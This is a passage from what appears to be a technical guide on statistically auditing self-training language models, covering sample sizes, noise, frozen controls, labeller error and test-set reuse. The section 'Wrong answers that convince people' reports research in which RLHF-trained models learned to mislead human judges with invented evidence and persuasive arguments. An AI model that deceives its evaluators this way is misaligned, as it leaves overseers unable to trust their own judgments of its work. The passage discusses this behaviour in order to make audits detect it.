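For a fixed number of labels, collecting more answers per prompt increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so one answer per prompt is best whenever prompts differ in difficulty. In the example, 250 labels on 250 prompts give a standard error of 1.9 points. Using them on 50 prompts with five answers each gives 3.2 points, which is no better than 90 prompts with one answer each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives the same derivation for another kind of estimate and states its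 assumption that more independent prompts are available at no extra cost.

In experiments, as in the algebra, testing more questions reduced error more than collecting repeated answers to the same ones. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) compared two ways for a model to search a collection of web pages before answering. Almost the same number of tokens covered either 446 questions with one answer per search, for a standard error of 1.03 points, or 174 questions with five, for a standard error of 1.54. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance on a multiple-choice benchmark. Asking every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls for more questions and, once those ran out, for different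 wordings of the prompt.

Answers to the same prompt, like questions about the same document, are not independent. In the example with 50 prompts, treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.9 points instead of the correct 3.2. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each prompt, then computing the standard error from those averages. The Python library *evalci* (2026) computes standard errors that account for repeated answers.

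### When repeated answers still help

The result changes if most of the human work goes into each prompt rather than each answer. Suppose working out the correct answer takes ten minutes and checking one model answer against it takes one minute. The best number of answers per prompt is the square root of (*W*/*B*) × (time per prompt / time per answer), here √(1.25 × 10), or about 3.5. Taking four answers per prompt instead of one would cut the labelling time needed for a given precision by about a quarter. If a program can do the checking, extra answers take no human time.

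Repeats are especially useful in a paired comparison, where the model's own noise makes up more of the remaining variance. In the example, suppose training changes 5% of all prompts from always right to always wrong. Without noise, about 125 prompts would be enough to detect the drop. But the uncertain prompts add random flips, with 5% of all prompts changing from right to wrong by chance and another 5% from wrong to right. This raises the total flip rate to 15%, and the audit then needs about 370 prompts.

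Averaging four answers per prompt from each checkpoint would reduce the number of prompts needed from about 370 to about 185, so people would have to work out half as many correct answers. But if they had to label every output separately, the total would rise from about 740 labels to 1,480.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, noise in the answers usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions. In one comparison of two training runs on 500 software tasks, averaging results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Averaging over checkpoints suits a slow drift, but it would make it harder to tell when a sudden collapse happened.

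Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise. If a model's chances of success on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, at temperature zero it always gets the same half right and the other half wrong. The variance between repeated answers to the same question disappears, but the variance between questions rises by the same amount, so an audit with one answer per question is no more precise. The change can also shift accuracy, for example from 67% to 75% if the chances are spread evenly from one third to 100%. Ning and colleagues found that temperature zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, while the standard error of their comparison stayed almost the same (2.38 points against 2.36). An audit should use whatever temperature the model's users will get.

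### Apparent losses in a model that never trained

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how much of the change in a self-training experiment was noise. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, for three rounds of 256 mathematics problems each, and compared several methods:

- **STaR** trains the model on those of its own solutions that reach the known correct answer.
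- **Majority-vote training** keeps the solutions that agree with the most common of eight answers.
- **Distillation** trains the model on correct solutions from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. It is not self-training, and the researchers included it to check that their tests could detect real gains.
- **A policy-gradient method** uses the majority vote as a reward and also makes the losing answers less probable.

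The evaluation also included a frozen, untrained copy of the model as a control. At every checkpoint, each model answered every test problem 128 times at a temperature of 0.8 and once at temperature zero.

Single answers at temperature zero were badly misleading. On 200 problems from MATH-500, a standard benchmark, the frozen model appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six others between two runs. A researcher who saw only those counts would have concluded that training destroyed more abilities than it created. Estimates from 128 answers per problem showed one loss and no gains. On one of the supposedly lost problems, the model's success rate was 89.8% in both runs.

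Xu and colleagues then tested whether batching caused the flips. Between two runs, 16 of 200 verdicts changed when 64 requests ran at once, and 4 changed when requests ran one at a time. Batching was therefore the main cause, but a developer using an outside service can't remove all of the noise by sending requests one at a time.

The main measurement used 1,163 problems that the model solved roughly half the time, since these are the most likely to change. A problem counted as solved at the start if at least half of its 128 answers were right. It counted as lost if that share then fell below 41% and didn't climb back to 59%.

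| Model | Average accuracy | Problems lost | Problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen control (median) | no training | 8 | 10 |
| STaR | 55.0% to 60.6% | 106 | 149 |
| Majority-vote training | 55.0% to 59.0% | 88 | 145 |
| Distillation | 55.0% to 54.6% | 177 | 161 |

Both self-training methods raised average accuracy, but the trained models lost 88 to 106 abilities, 11 to 13 times as many as the control appeared to lose. More than half of these losses exceeded 23.4 points, and no problem's success rate moved by more than that in any frozen comparison. One problem was to write 199 in binary and compare the number of ones and zeros. The original model solved it in 104 of 128 attempts, but after majority-vote training the model solved it in only 8. It usually wrote the correct binary number and then miscounted the ones.

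Distillation's 177 losses are mostly an artifact of the limit on answer length. The student copied its teacher's long-winded style, and the share of answers cut off by the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. Among the answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. The frozen control could not reveal this problem because its style didn't change. The researchers found it by recording how many answers were cut off.

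On a separate set of 60 competition problems, distillation improved 8 to 11 of the 22 that the original model almost never solved, while the self-training methods improved at most two. The evidence was inconclusive for the ten problems that the original model had never solved in 1,408 attempts.

### Counts of lost problems need larger samples

Xu and colleagues estimate that counting losses and gains takes about ten times as much data as measuring average accuracy, because every problem contributes to the average but only those that cross a threshold are counted as losses or gains. To distinguish STaR from majority-vote training by the balance of losses and gains, they needed roughly 249 changed problems per method. A pilot with 112 problems produced 24 changed problems.

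A second pilot produced a false safety warning. The researchers gave the STaR model ten mildly harmful requests and found that its refusal rate had fallen by ten points, or one request. With 50 requests and four answers to each, the drop disappeared. They then ran the larger test three times on the same saved checkpoints from majority-vote training. The refusal rate fell by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. Only the 11.5-point drop was statistically significant, so someone who had run only that test could have published a finding that training had damaged safety.

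Here too, repeated answers were a poor substitute for more prompts. The 200 answers carried about as much information as 70 to 110 independent ones, and the test could reliably detect only changes of about eleven points or more. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that any change in the model's refusals after self-training was probably smaller than that.

### Variation between training runs

Training is also random. A number called the seed determines the starting values of newly added parameters, the order of the examples and the random draws during generation. With three different seeds, STaR raised accuracy on the same 175 problems by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points. Majority-vote training changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, and lost between 0.55 and 1.53 problems for each one gained. In the first run, the usual interval from resampling the problems was only about a third as wide as that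 range.

The policy-gradient method varied even more on competition problems. All three runs ended with the model repeating itself until it hit the length limit, but one broke down in the first round, one in the second and one in the third. In the run that failed in the second round, the majority vote's accuracy on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, while the share of test answers that were cut off rose from 47% to 96%.

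For an audit, this variation is different from noise in the answers. A checkpoint that got worse because of an unlucky seed is still worse, and the audit should flag it. But more labels on that checkpoint will not show how the method would do in another run. For claims about a method, Xu and colleagues recommend at least three seeds, all tested on the same problems.

The experiment used one base model, three rounds and about 270 training steps, and it trained only small adapters, which are extra parameters added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The 1,163 problems were chosen because the model's results on them were likely to change, and the model had probably seen many of them before the experiment, so the share it lost is not a forgetting rate for ordinary use. A program graded everything by comparing final answers with known solutions, so it could grade about 600,000 answers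 per method on the main set, more than any human audit could. An audit with one human label per prompt can estimate average accuracy, but it cannot reliably show which individual problems the model has lost.

### How to build a frozen control

A developer who only wants to know whether average accuracy fell doesn't need a frozen control, because the paired test already allows for random flips. The control is necessary for counting broken items, and it also helps if the server software or the grading program may have changed since the last audit.

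For a single loop, the developer can run the old checkpoint twice on the audit inputs at the same time as the new one, using the same temperature, length limit and grader for all three runs. Differences between the two old runs are noise. As before, people may need to label only the disagreements, so most of the extra work is computation. Research groups that compare several methods may not need extra runs, because each of their experiments starts by evaluating the same untrained model, and any two of those evaluations form a frozen comparison. Xu and colleagues had eleven such evaluations on the competition problems, which gave 110 comparisons when they counted both orders.

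One comparison is not enough, because the control is also a noisy measurement. In the earlier example, two runs of the old checkpoint on 220 inputs would show 11 broken items on average, but anything from 5 to 17 would be ordinary. This noise nearly misled Xu and colleagues when they looked for new abilities, meaning problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training and solved at least once afterwards. The frozen model appeared to gain 7 of 25 such problems, each through a single correct answer that came by chance. Requiring two correct answers reduced these false gains to zero in that comparison. Over all 110 comparisons, however, the frozen model's rate of false gains was 5.8%, higher than the 4.8% rate of gains for one version of majority-vote training.

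With four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimate of this false-gain rate could have ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used. Keeping the estimate within two points of the full result took at least nine. The control also needs as many checkpoints as the trained model, because noise can move a problem across the threshold at each one. On the 1,163 problems, a control with two checkpoints showed five false losses, while controls with four showed a median of eight.

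A calculation can sometimes replace the extra runs. For the estimates based on 128 answers, one that treated each answer as an independent draw predicted three gains and four losses between two runs of the frozen model, and the measured medians were four gains and three losses. At temperature zero, the same calculation predicts no changes, but 18.9% of the frozen model's verdicts on those problems changed.

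## How do labelling errors limit what an audit can detect?

The calculations so far assume that every human verdict is correct, but labellers reject some correct outputs and accept some wrong ones. Errors at a steady rate make a decline look smaller than it is, which a larger sample can compensate for. But if the error rate changes between rounds, an audit can show a decline that never happened or miss a real one, and extra labels don't help.

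### How label errors shrink a drop

Two rates describe a group of labellers. Their sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that they accept, and their specificity is the share of wrong outputs that they reject. The outputs they accept are a mixture of correct ones and wrong ones that slipped through:

measured accuracy = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this to AI judges and rearrange it as

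measured accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true accuracy + (1 − specificity)

The last term stays the same when the model gets worse, so it disappears when we subtract one round's result from another's:

measured drop = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true drop

Statisticians call the factor in brackets Youden's *J*. It is 1 for perfect labellers and 0 for labellers who guess.

Suppose labellers reject 10% of correct outputs and accept 10% of wrong ones, so *J* is 0.8. If a model is 90% accurate, then out of 100 outputs they accept 81 of the 90 correct ones and 1 of the 10 wrong ones, and measure its accuracy as 82%. If its accuracy falls to 85%, they measure 78%, so a five-point drop looks like four points. Verdicts also vary more at 82% than at 90%. The smaller drop and the extra noise each multiply the number of labels needed by about 1.5, raising it from about 250 to about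 600.

| Errors in each direction | 90% appears as | 85% appears as | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% | 250 |
| 5% | 86% | 81.5% | 400 |
| 10% | 82% | 78% | 600 |
| 20% | 74% | 71% | 1,350 |

These numbers apply when the developer knows the measured baseline (82% in the third row) from long experience with the same labellers. If the developer instead compared a human result of 82% with an automatic grader's baseline of 90%, almost every large audit would raise an alarm.

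Label errors can increase the number of items needed even more in a paired comparison. The earlier example needed about 220 items. If people judge each output separately with a 10% error rate, they will sometimes give identical answers opposite verdicts, which look like flips. The apparent flip rate then rises from 9% to about 24%, and the audit needs about 920 items. Giving identical answers one shared verdict prevents most of this increase. If people label only the disagreements, the audit needs about 310 items.

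### Error rates in expert-checked benchmarks

Labelling error rates can exceed 10%. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks in which automatic tests decide whether a model's code works. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), a filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

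Some tests were too strict and rejected working code, which lowers sensitivity. Others checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass, which lowers specificity. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Other recent checks found a wide range of error rates:

- *SALUS* (2026) reviewed a random 200 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 68 (34%). The benchmark's maintainers had published an update after a manual review of their own, but it left 47 of the 68 unchanged.
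- *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that about 41% of the labels it audited in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, were wrong.
- *Jais 3* (2026) removed 5.3% of 69,168 items from a group of Arabic benchmarks, with rates from 0.6% to 18.2%. It also cites earlier estimates of at least 3.3% across ten standard test sets and 6.49% for MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test.

Labelling errors can persist because people building new benchmarks copy items from earlier ones and assume the old answers are correct, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found for several well-known sets.

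These errors are in fixed answer keys and tests, so they don't directly measure how often people misjudge new outputs, but they show that expert review leaves many errors behind. They also tend to be concentrated among the items that models appear to fail, and the same happens in an audit. If a model is 90% accurate and labellers misjudge 10% of both its correct and its incorrect outputs, they reject 18 outputs in 100 on average, and 9 of those are correct.

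### When labellers' standards change

A fixed answer key at least applies the same standard to every checkpoint, but human labellers may become stricter or more lenient as they tire, as new labellers join or as the instructions change. Suppose 90% of outputs are correct and labellers wrongly reject 8% of correct answers this month, up from 5%. Measured accuracy then falls by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points even though the model hasn't changed.

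A larger sample makes this problem worse because it measures the false drop more precisely. If labellers also accept 5% of wrong answers, an audit designed for a 5% false alarm rate will raise a false alarm about 35% of the time with 250 labels, 78% with 1,000 and 96% with 2,000.

An audit can miss a decline if labellers become more lenient. Suppose true accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. If labellers accept 90% of correct outputs throughout, but their acceptance of wrong outputs rises from 10% to 37%, measured accuracy will stay at 82%.

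*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how such leniency can develop. Over several rounds of evaluation, people tended to trust fluent answers, fill in gaps themselves and drift from applying the stated criteria to judging whether an answer seemed generally informative. The study is qualitative, so it gives no estimate of how large the effect would be in an audit.

### Wrong answers that convince people

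Labellers can also make more errors because the model's outputs have changed. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a prediction of human ratings. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories, using two different scoring models, and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge 250 outputs from before and after training in each setting, with three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program.

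| Setting | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scoring model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general scoring model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented evidence and more consistent arguments, and their faulty programs often passed the simple tests the human judges wrote. People spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the originals, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference.

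Changes of this size would prevent an audit from detecting a decline. Suppose again that labellers accept 90% of correct outputs and that true accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. If acceptance of wrong outputs rises as it did for programs, measured accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. With either set of question-answering figures, measured accuracy rises by more than a point.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the original experiment inflated the effect it reported. The software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the scoring models never received the stories. With no way to learn the correct answers, the model could only learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one setting, and also switched to a newer model, training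 raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

Their criticism seriously weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it is less reassuring about self-training, because the filters in a self-training loop don't check outputs against the truth either. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that models trained against an imperfect AI judge learned wrong answers that the judge rewarded.

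*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for a warmer style raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average, so a model can become more pleasant as it becomes less accurate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted wrong answers especially often when they saw only arguments for the AI's answer. Of the answers people accepted, the smallest share were wrong when they saw arguments on both sides. Neither study followed human labellers through the rounds of a self-training loop, so we don't know how quickly the model would learn to mislead them.

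### Mixing old and new outputs

A developer can guard against changes in labellers' standards by having them label the old checkpoint's outputs again alongside the new one's, in random order and without knowing which checkpoint produced which. If the labellers have become stricter, they are stricter with both checkpoints, so the change no longer looks like a decline in the model. This adds a second set of outputs to label in every round, but the developer can avoid much of the extra labelling by running both checkpoints on the same inputs and having only the outputs that differ labelled.

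Mixing doesn't protect against persuasive answers. The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment also didn't know which model had written an output, and they accepted the trained model's wrong answers more often than the other model's. If a question has a single correct answer, the developer can hide the model's explanation and show only the answer. For essays or proofs, where the explanation is the output, labellers need more time or a critique of the output.

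### Seeded items with known verdicts

To find out whether labellers are making more errors, a developer can add outputs to the audit that experts have already confirmed as correct or wrong. The share of these correct outputs that labellers accept estimates sensitivity, and the share of the wrong ones that they reject estimates specificity.

*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. The difference, *J*, is 0.34. If an audit's labellers performed like this, a five-point drop would look like a 1.7-point drop, and detecting it would take about 2,600 labels.

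Many seeds are needed because error rates are hard to measure. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 92% with the usual settings takes about 380 correct seeds, more than the 250 labels in the original audit. A smaller set can reveal only a large change in standards.

Experts can instead recheck a sample of the labellers' ordinary verdicts. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method for deciding whether a batch of labels is good enough without estimating its exact error rate. They found it can cut the number of rechecks by up to half.

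Rechecking current outputs also tests labellers on the newest checkpoint's mistakes. Wrong seeds from an early checkpoint may be easier to spot, so they can make labellers look more reliable than they are.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Once the developer has estimates of sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests converts measured accuracy back into true accuracy:

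true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, a measured 82% becomes (0.82 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 90%.

Dividing the measured four-point drop by 0.8 removes the bias and gives the actual drop of five points, but it also enlarges the sampling noise by the same factor. The audit therefore still needs about 600 labels, even if the error rates are known exactly.

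Estimated error rates add noise of their own. With *n* audit labels, *m*₁ correct seeds and *m*₀ wrong seeds, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy as

variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

Here *p* is measured accuracy, *θ* is true accuracy, *s* is sensitivity and *c* is specificity. With 600 audit labels and perfectly known error rates, the standard error in the example is 2.0 points. Estimating the rates from 100 correct seeds and 100 wrong ones nearly doubles it, to 3.9 points. Most of the added noise comes from the estimate of sensitivity, because most of the model's outputs are correct. Using 180 correct seeds and 20 wrong ones reduces the standard error to 3.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, with about ten seeds of each kind, to find a good split.

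When the error rates are uncertain, the correction can produce impossible results. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected rate is negative when the measured rate is below the false positive rate. In the running example, a measured accuracy of 92% would be corrected to 102.5%.

Labelling errors can also reverse a comparison between two models if labellers find one model's errors harder to spot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. One was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind with one AI judge and 22 with another. The uncorrected scores were wrong by less. The same algebra applies to human labellers, so a developer who suspects that the new checkpoint is more persuasive needs separate error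 rates for each checkpoint. Estimating these requires more seeds, and in Fiedler's example the intervals were too wide to be useful.

### More labellers per item or more items

Another remedy is to have two people label each output independently and a third settle their disagreements. If each person independently mislabels 10% of outputs, the first two disagree on 18% of them, and the final label is wrong on 2.8%. The audit then needs about 330 outputs instead of 600. But each output takes an average of 2.18 labels, so the total rises from 600 labels to about 715. Even if the third person never makes a mistake, the total is about 600.

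In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a general version of this result for choosing the better of two yes-or-no classifiers. If the label budget is large enough, one label on each of many items is better than a majority vote on fewer. With three labels per item, the vote increases the measured gap between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5. Spending those labels on three times as many items improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and smaller budgets, and single labels were consistently best.

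Dorner and Hardt list exceptions where extra labels can be worthwhile: when the exact accuracy matters, when items are expensive to obtain, or when label errors favour the worse model. A developer can also ask for a second verdict only where it is most useful. In the running example, a second person could check only the outputs that the first rejects, and an output would count as wrong only if both reject it. This needs about 355 outputs and 420 verdicts, compared with 600 of each for single labels. The numbers are lower because the second person recovers correct outputs that the first rejected. But the rule also lets more wrong outputs through, so it is a poor choice if the model's mistakes are becoming more convincing.

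Majority voting does not protect against a wrong answer that convinces most people. If each labeller independently had a 65% chance of accepting a wrong answer, as in one of Wen and colleagues' settings, a majority of three would accept it 72% of the time. Independent judgments from better-informed people are more useful. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had engineers form their own view from the task, the tests and a reference solution before they saw the automated analysis, then sent disagreements for further review.

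More labellers per item are also necessary when people legitimately disagree, such as over whether a comment is offensive. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) ran simulations based on such data. They found that adding items helps most when the goal is to match the majority verdict, but that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten labellers per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 labellers per item when they measured distance from the average rating. When they instead counted the items on which one model came closer than the other, extra items helped more than extra labellers.

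## Why must the labels be new in each round?

A developer could save a lot of labelling by testing every checkpoint on one fixed audit sample. If each question has a single correct answer, people would have to work out the answers only once. The saving is smaller for essays and proofs, because every checkpoint writes new ones that people have to judge.

A reused sample of labels becomes a worse test of the model because the questions people ask change over time, and because a training loop that uses the sample to choose checkpoints gradually adapts to it. Statistical corrections can limit the damage from this adaptation, but measuring how the model handles new kinds of questions requires new inputs.

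### When the inputs change

Suppose a model correctly answered 90% of the questions people were asking when the developer drew the sample. Since then, a fifth of the traffic has shifted to a new kind of question, which the model gets right 60% of the time. Its accuracy is now 84%, but it still scores 90% on the old sample because that sample contains none of the new questions.

Methods for reusing test data usually assume that the data distribution doesn't shift. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tests each new version of a model on a shared test set, and lists the system's inability to detect such shifts as a limitation. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), which deals with medical software, instead assumes a new batch of labelled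 cases in every period.

### How a loop adapts to an old sample

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study loops that propose changed versions of a system, test these candidates on a fixed set and promote one if it seems better. They identify three sources of false promotions. In the examples below, the test set has 2,000 items, and each candidate has a flip rate of 9% against the current system.

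- **Choosing among several candidates.** As in the earlier example of 99 useless changes, picking the best score favours lucky candidates. With eight candidates that are no better than the current system, and independent errors, the best will look almost one point better on average.
- **Repeated testing.** If each round has a 5% chance of a false promotion, 20 independent rounds have a 64% chance of at least one.
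- **Building new candidates from earlier results.** Once the results on the set influence what the loop tries next, the candidates are no longer independent of the set.

A stricter threshold can correct for the errors that come from choosing among candidates and from repeated testing, which new items in every round would not prevent. But ordinary corrections don't account for candidates that depend on earlier results.

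In an extreme case, a developer submits 99 sets of random guesses on 2,000 yes-or-no questions and learns the score of each set. The developer then flips the answers in every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 99. The combined answers will score about 57% on these questions and 50% on any others. The excess is more than six standard errors, so it passes a standard correction for 100 tests, which sets the threshold at only about 3.3.

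Real loops get less information from each test, but some have very loose rules for accepting changes. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that accepted any gain above zero on its held-out set, so a change could pass with seven flips in its favour and six against. With thirteen flips, a change with no real effect would pass half the time, because each flip would be equally likely to go either way.

Shafayat and colleagues tested a remedy that also chooses a checkpoint by its score, stopping training when accuracy on 174 held-out problems peaks. This gave them a good stopping point, but the peak score is probably higher than the checkpoint's true accuracy, so measuring that accuracy takes a new sample.

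### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

A test set stays useful for longer if the developer learns less from each use. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea in a method called the reusable holdout (a holdout is data kept out of training). One version compares a model's average result on the training data with its average result on the holdout. If the two are close, the developer receives only a confirmation. Otherwise, the developer receives the holdout result with random noise added.

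They also gave a simple counting argument. If everything the developer has learned from the holdout fits into *k* bits, the developer could have learned at most 2ᵏ different things, so at most 2ᵏ different models could come next. If a test has a probability β of being wrong about each of these models, the probability that it is wrong about at least one of them is at most 2ᵏβ.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a similar method for competition leaderboards. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best, so competitors can't learn from small chance differences. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so in the guessing example, four times as many submissions would roughly double the false gain, from 7 points to 14. With the Ladder, the error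 grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

Renggli and colleagues used the counting argument to set sample sizes. Suppose a developer wants to measure the accuracy of 32 successive models to within five percentage points, with 99.99% reliability. Their conservative formula requires 2,536 labels if the people building the models never see the results. If they see a pass or fail after each test, there are 2³² possible sequences of results, and the formula requires 6,279. A new test set for every model would take about 81,000 labels.

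### How REUSE divides the error budget

Sun and colleagues build on these ideas in REUSE, a method that aims to make every promotion in a run a real improvement, with a probability of at least 95%. It works as follows:

1. Before the loop starts, the developer draws a fixed evaluation set that plays no other part in development.
2. In each round, the loop proposes *K* candidates, using only separate development data and earlier promotion decisions.
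3. The test counts the items that each candidate repairs and breaks compared with the current system, and applies the exact coin-toss test described earlier.
4. The loop learns only which candidate won promotion, or that none did. It never sees scores or results for single items.

The loop receives no information about the evaluation set except the test's decisions, so each possible history of decisions leads to one particular set of next candidates. All the comparisons that could occur are therefore fixed before testing begins, and the developer can divide the allowed error among them.

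If *p* promotions have occurred before round *t*, they could have fallen in any *p* of the *t* − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of *K* candidates. With one candidate per round, five promotions in 19 rounds could have happened in 11,628 ways. Each comparison then receives the error allowance

δ = α / ( *t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × number of histories × *K* )

where α is the error allowed over the whole run, here 5%. The factors with *t* and *p* keep the total within 5% however long the run lasts. Half of each allowance goes to the promotion test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

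The smallest gain that the test can reliably detect is approximately

minimum detectable improvement = √( 2 × flip rate × ln(2/δ) / *n* )

For 2,000 items, a flip rate of 9% and one candidate per round:

- In round 1, δ is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and the minimum is **2.1 points**.
- In round 20, after five promotions, δ is about one in four billion, and the minimum is **4.5 points**.

The transition from failing to passing is gradual in a sample of this size, and a gain exactly at the minimum passes about two times in three. A related class of tests also needs a rising threshold. Sun and colleagues prove that, for those tests, a threshold that grows substantially more slowly than this one eventually lets a suitably designed loop cause a false promotion.

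Small samples cannot meet these thresholds for long. With 250 items, the minimum difference in round 20 would be 12.8 points, but if 9% of items flip between two systems, their scores cannot differ by more than 9 points.

### What the REUSE experiment found

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land from a table of measurements. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran every method 30 times and used another 50,000 examples to check which promotions were real improvements. With an evaluation set of 2,000 items, the results were:

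| Promotion rule | Promotions | False promotions | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score among the candidates | 390 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Highest score, building on one of the four best versions so far | 429 | 89 | 6.72 points |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 193 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| 5% split equally among all 1,600 possible tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points |

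The separate 5% test is modeled on PACE, a method covered under "Can an audit stop as soon as the evidence is clear?". With 10,000 items, false promotions fell only to 71, 59 and 3 for the first three rules in the table and stayed at zero for the last two.

These results support strict testing, but they don't show that counting histories was necessary. The equal split doesn't account for the dependence on earlier results, and it made no false promotions either. It was much too strict with 2,000 items, but with 10,000 its final gain was 6.90 points, close to the 7.19 for REUSE.

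In REUSE, the loop also had access to 20,000 labelled development examples, which a small human audit would lack. It submitted a candidate to the evaluation set only if that candidate had already done clearly better on those examples. When the researchers removed this filter and tested one candidate in every round, promotions fell from 3.2 per run to 1.0.

The task was also much simpler than self-training a language model. Every example had a known label, and each candidate differed from the program it modified in at most two settings. Sun and colleagues name coding and the later stages of language-model training as next steps.

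### Reversing the test to catch a decline

REUSE certifies gains, so a developer who wants to detect a decline has to reverse it. The simplest way is to raise an alarm when broken items clearly outnumber repaired ones. The histories are then sequences of alarms. If no alarm has occurred, only one history is possible, so the threshold rises slowly. With the same 2,000 items and no earlier alarms, the test in round 20 could detect a drop of about 3.1 points.

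This version can save many labels. It needs about 850 items to detect a five-point drop in round 20 with 80% power. Drawing a new sample each round, with the same 5% limit on false alarms across all 20 rounds, would take about 480 items per round, or 9,600 in total.

The limit applies only to false alarms, and reusing labels makes later audits more likely to repeat a miss. Suppose accuracy falls in round 5 and stays low, and the developer compares each later checkpoint with one from before the fall. If each audit has an independent 20% chance of missing the drop, the chance that three audits all miss it is less than 1%. If all three use the same items and the first audit misses the drop because of an unlucky sample, the other two will probably miss it too.

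A developer who wants to limit missed declines can use a non-inferiority test, the strict rule described earlier. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes such a method, called TRUST, which requires extra evidence when the loop may have used the items before. Gao, Qi and Cui tested it on AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory and procedures, with 200 validation examples per task. When the agents accepted every change that raised the score, 45.59% of the accepted changes were not improvements, compared with 2.78% under TRUST.

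The formal guarantee is much weaker than that result. It allows up to 30% of accepted changes to be harmful, and it counts a change as harmful only if the loss is at least ten points. It also depends on a correction for reuse, and Gao and colleagues could not determine from the data how strong that correction should be.

### Reuse often does less harm than theory allows

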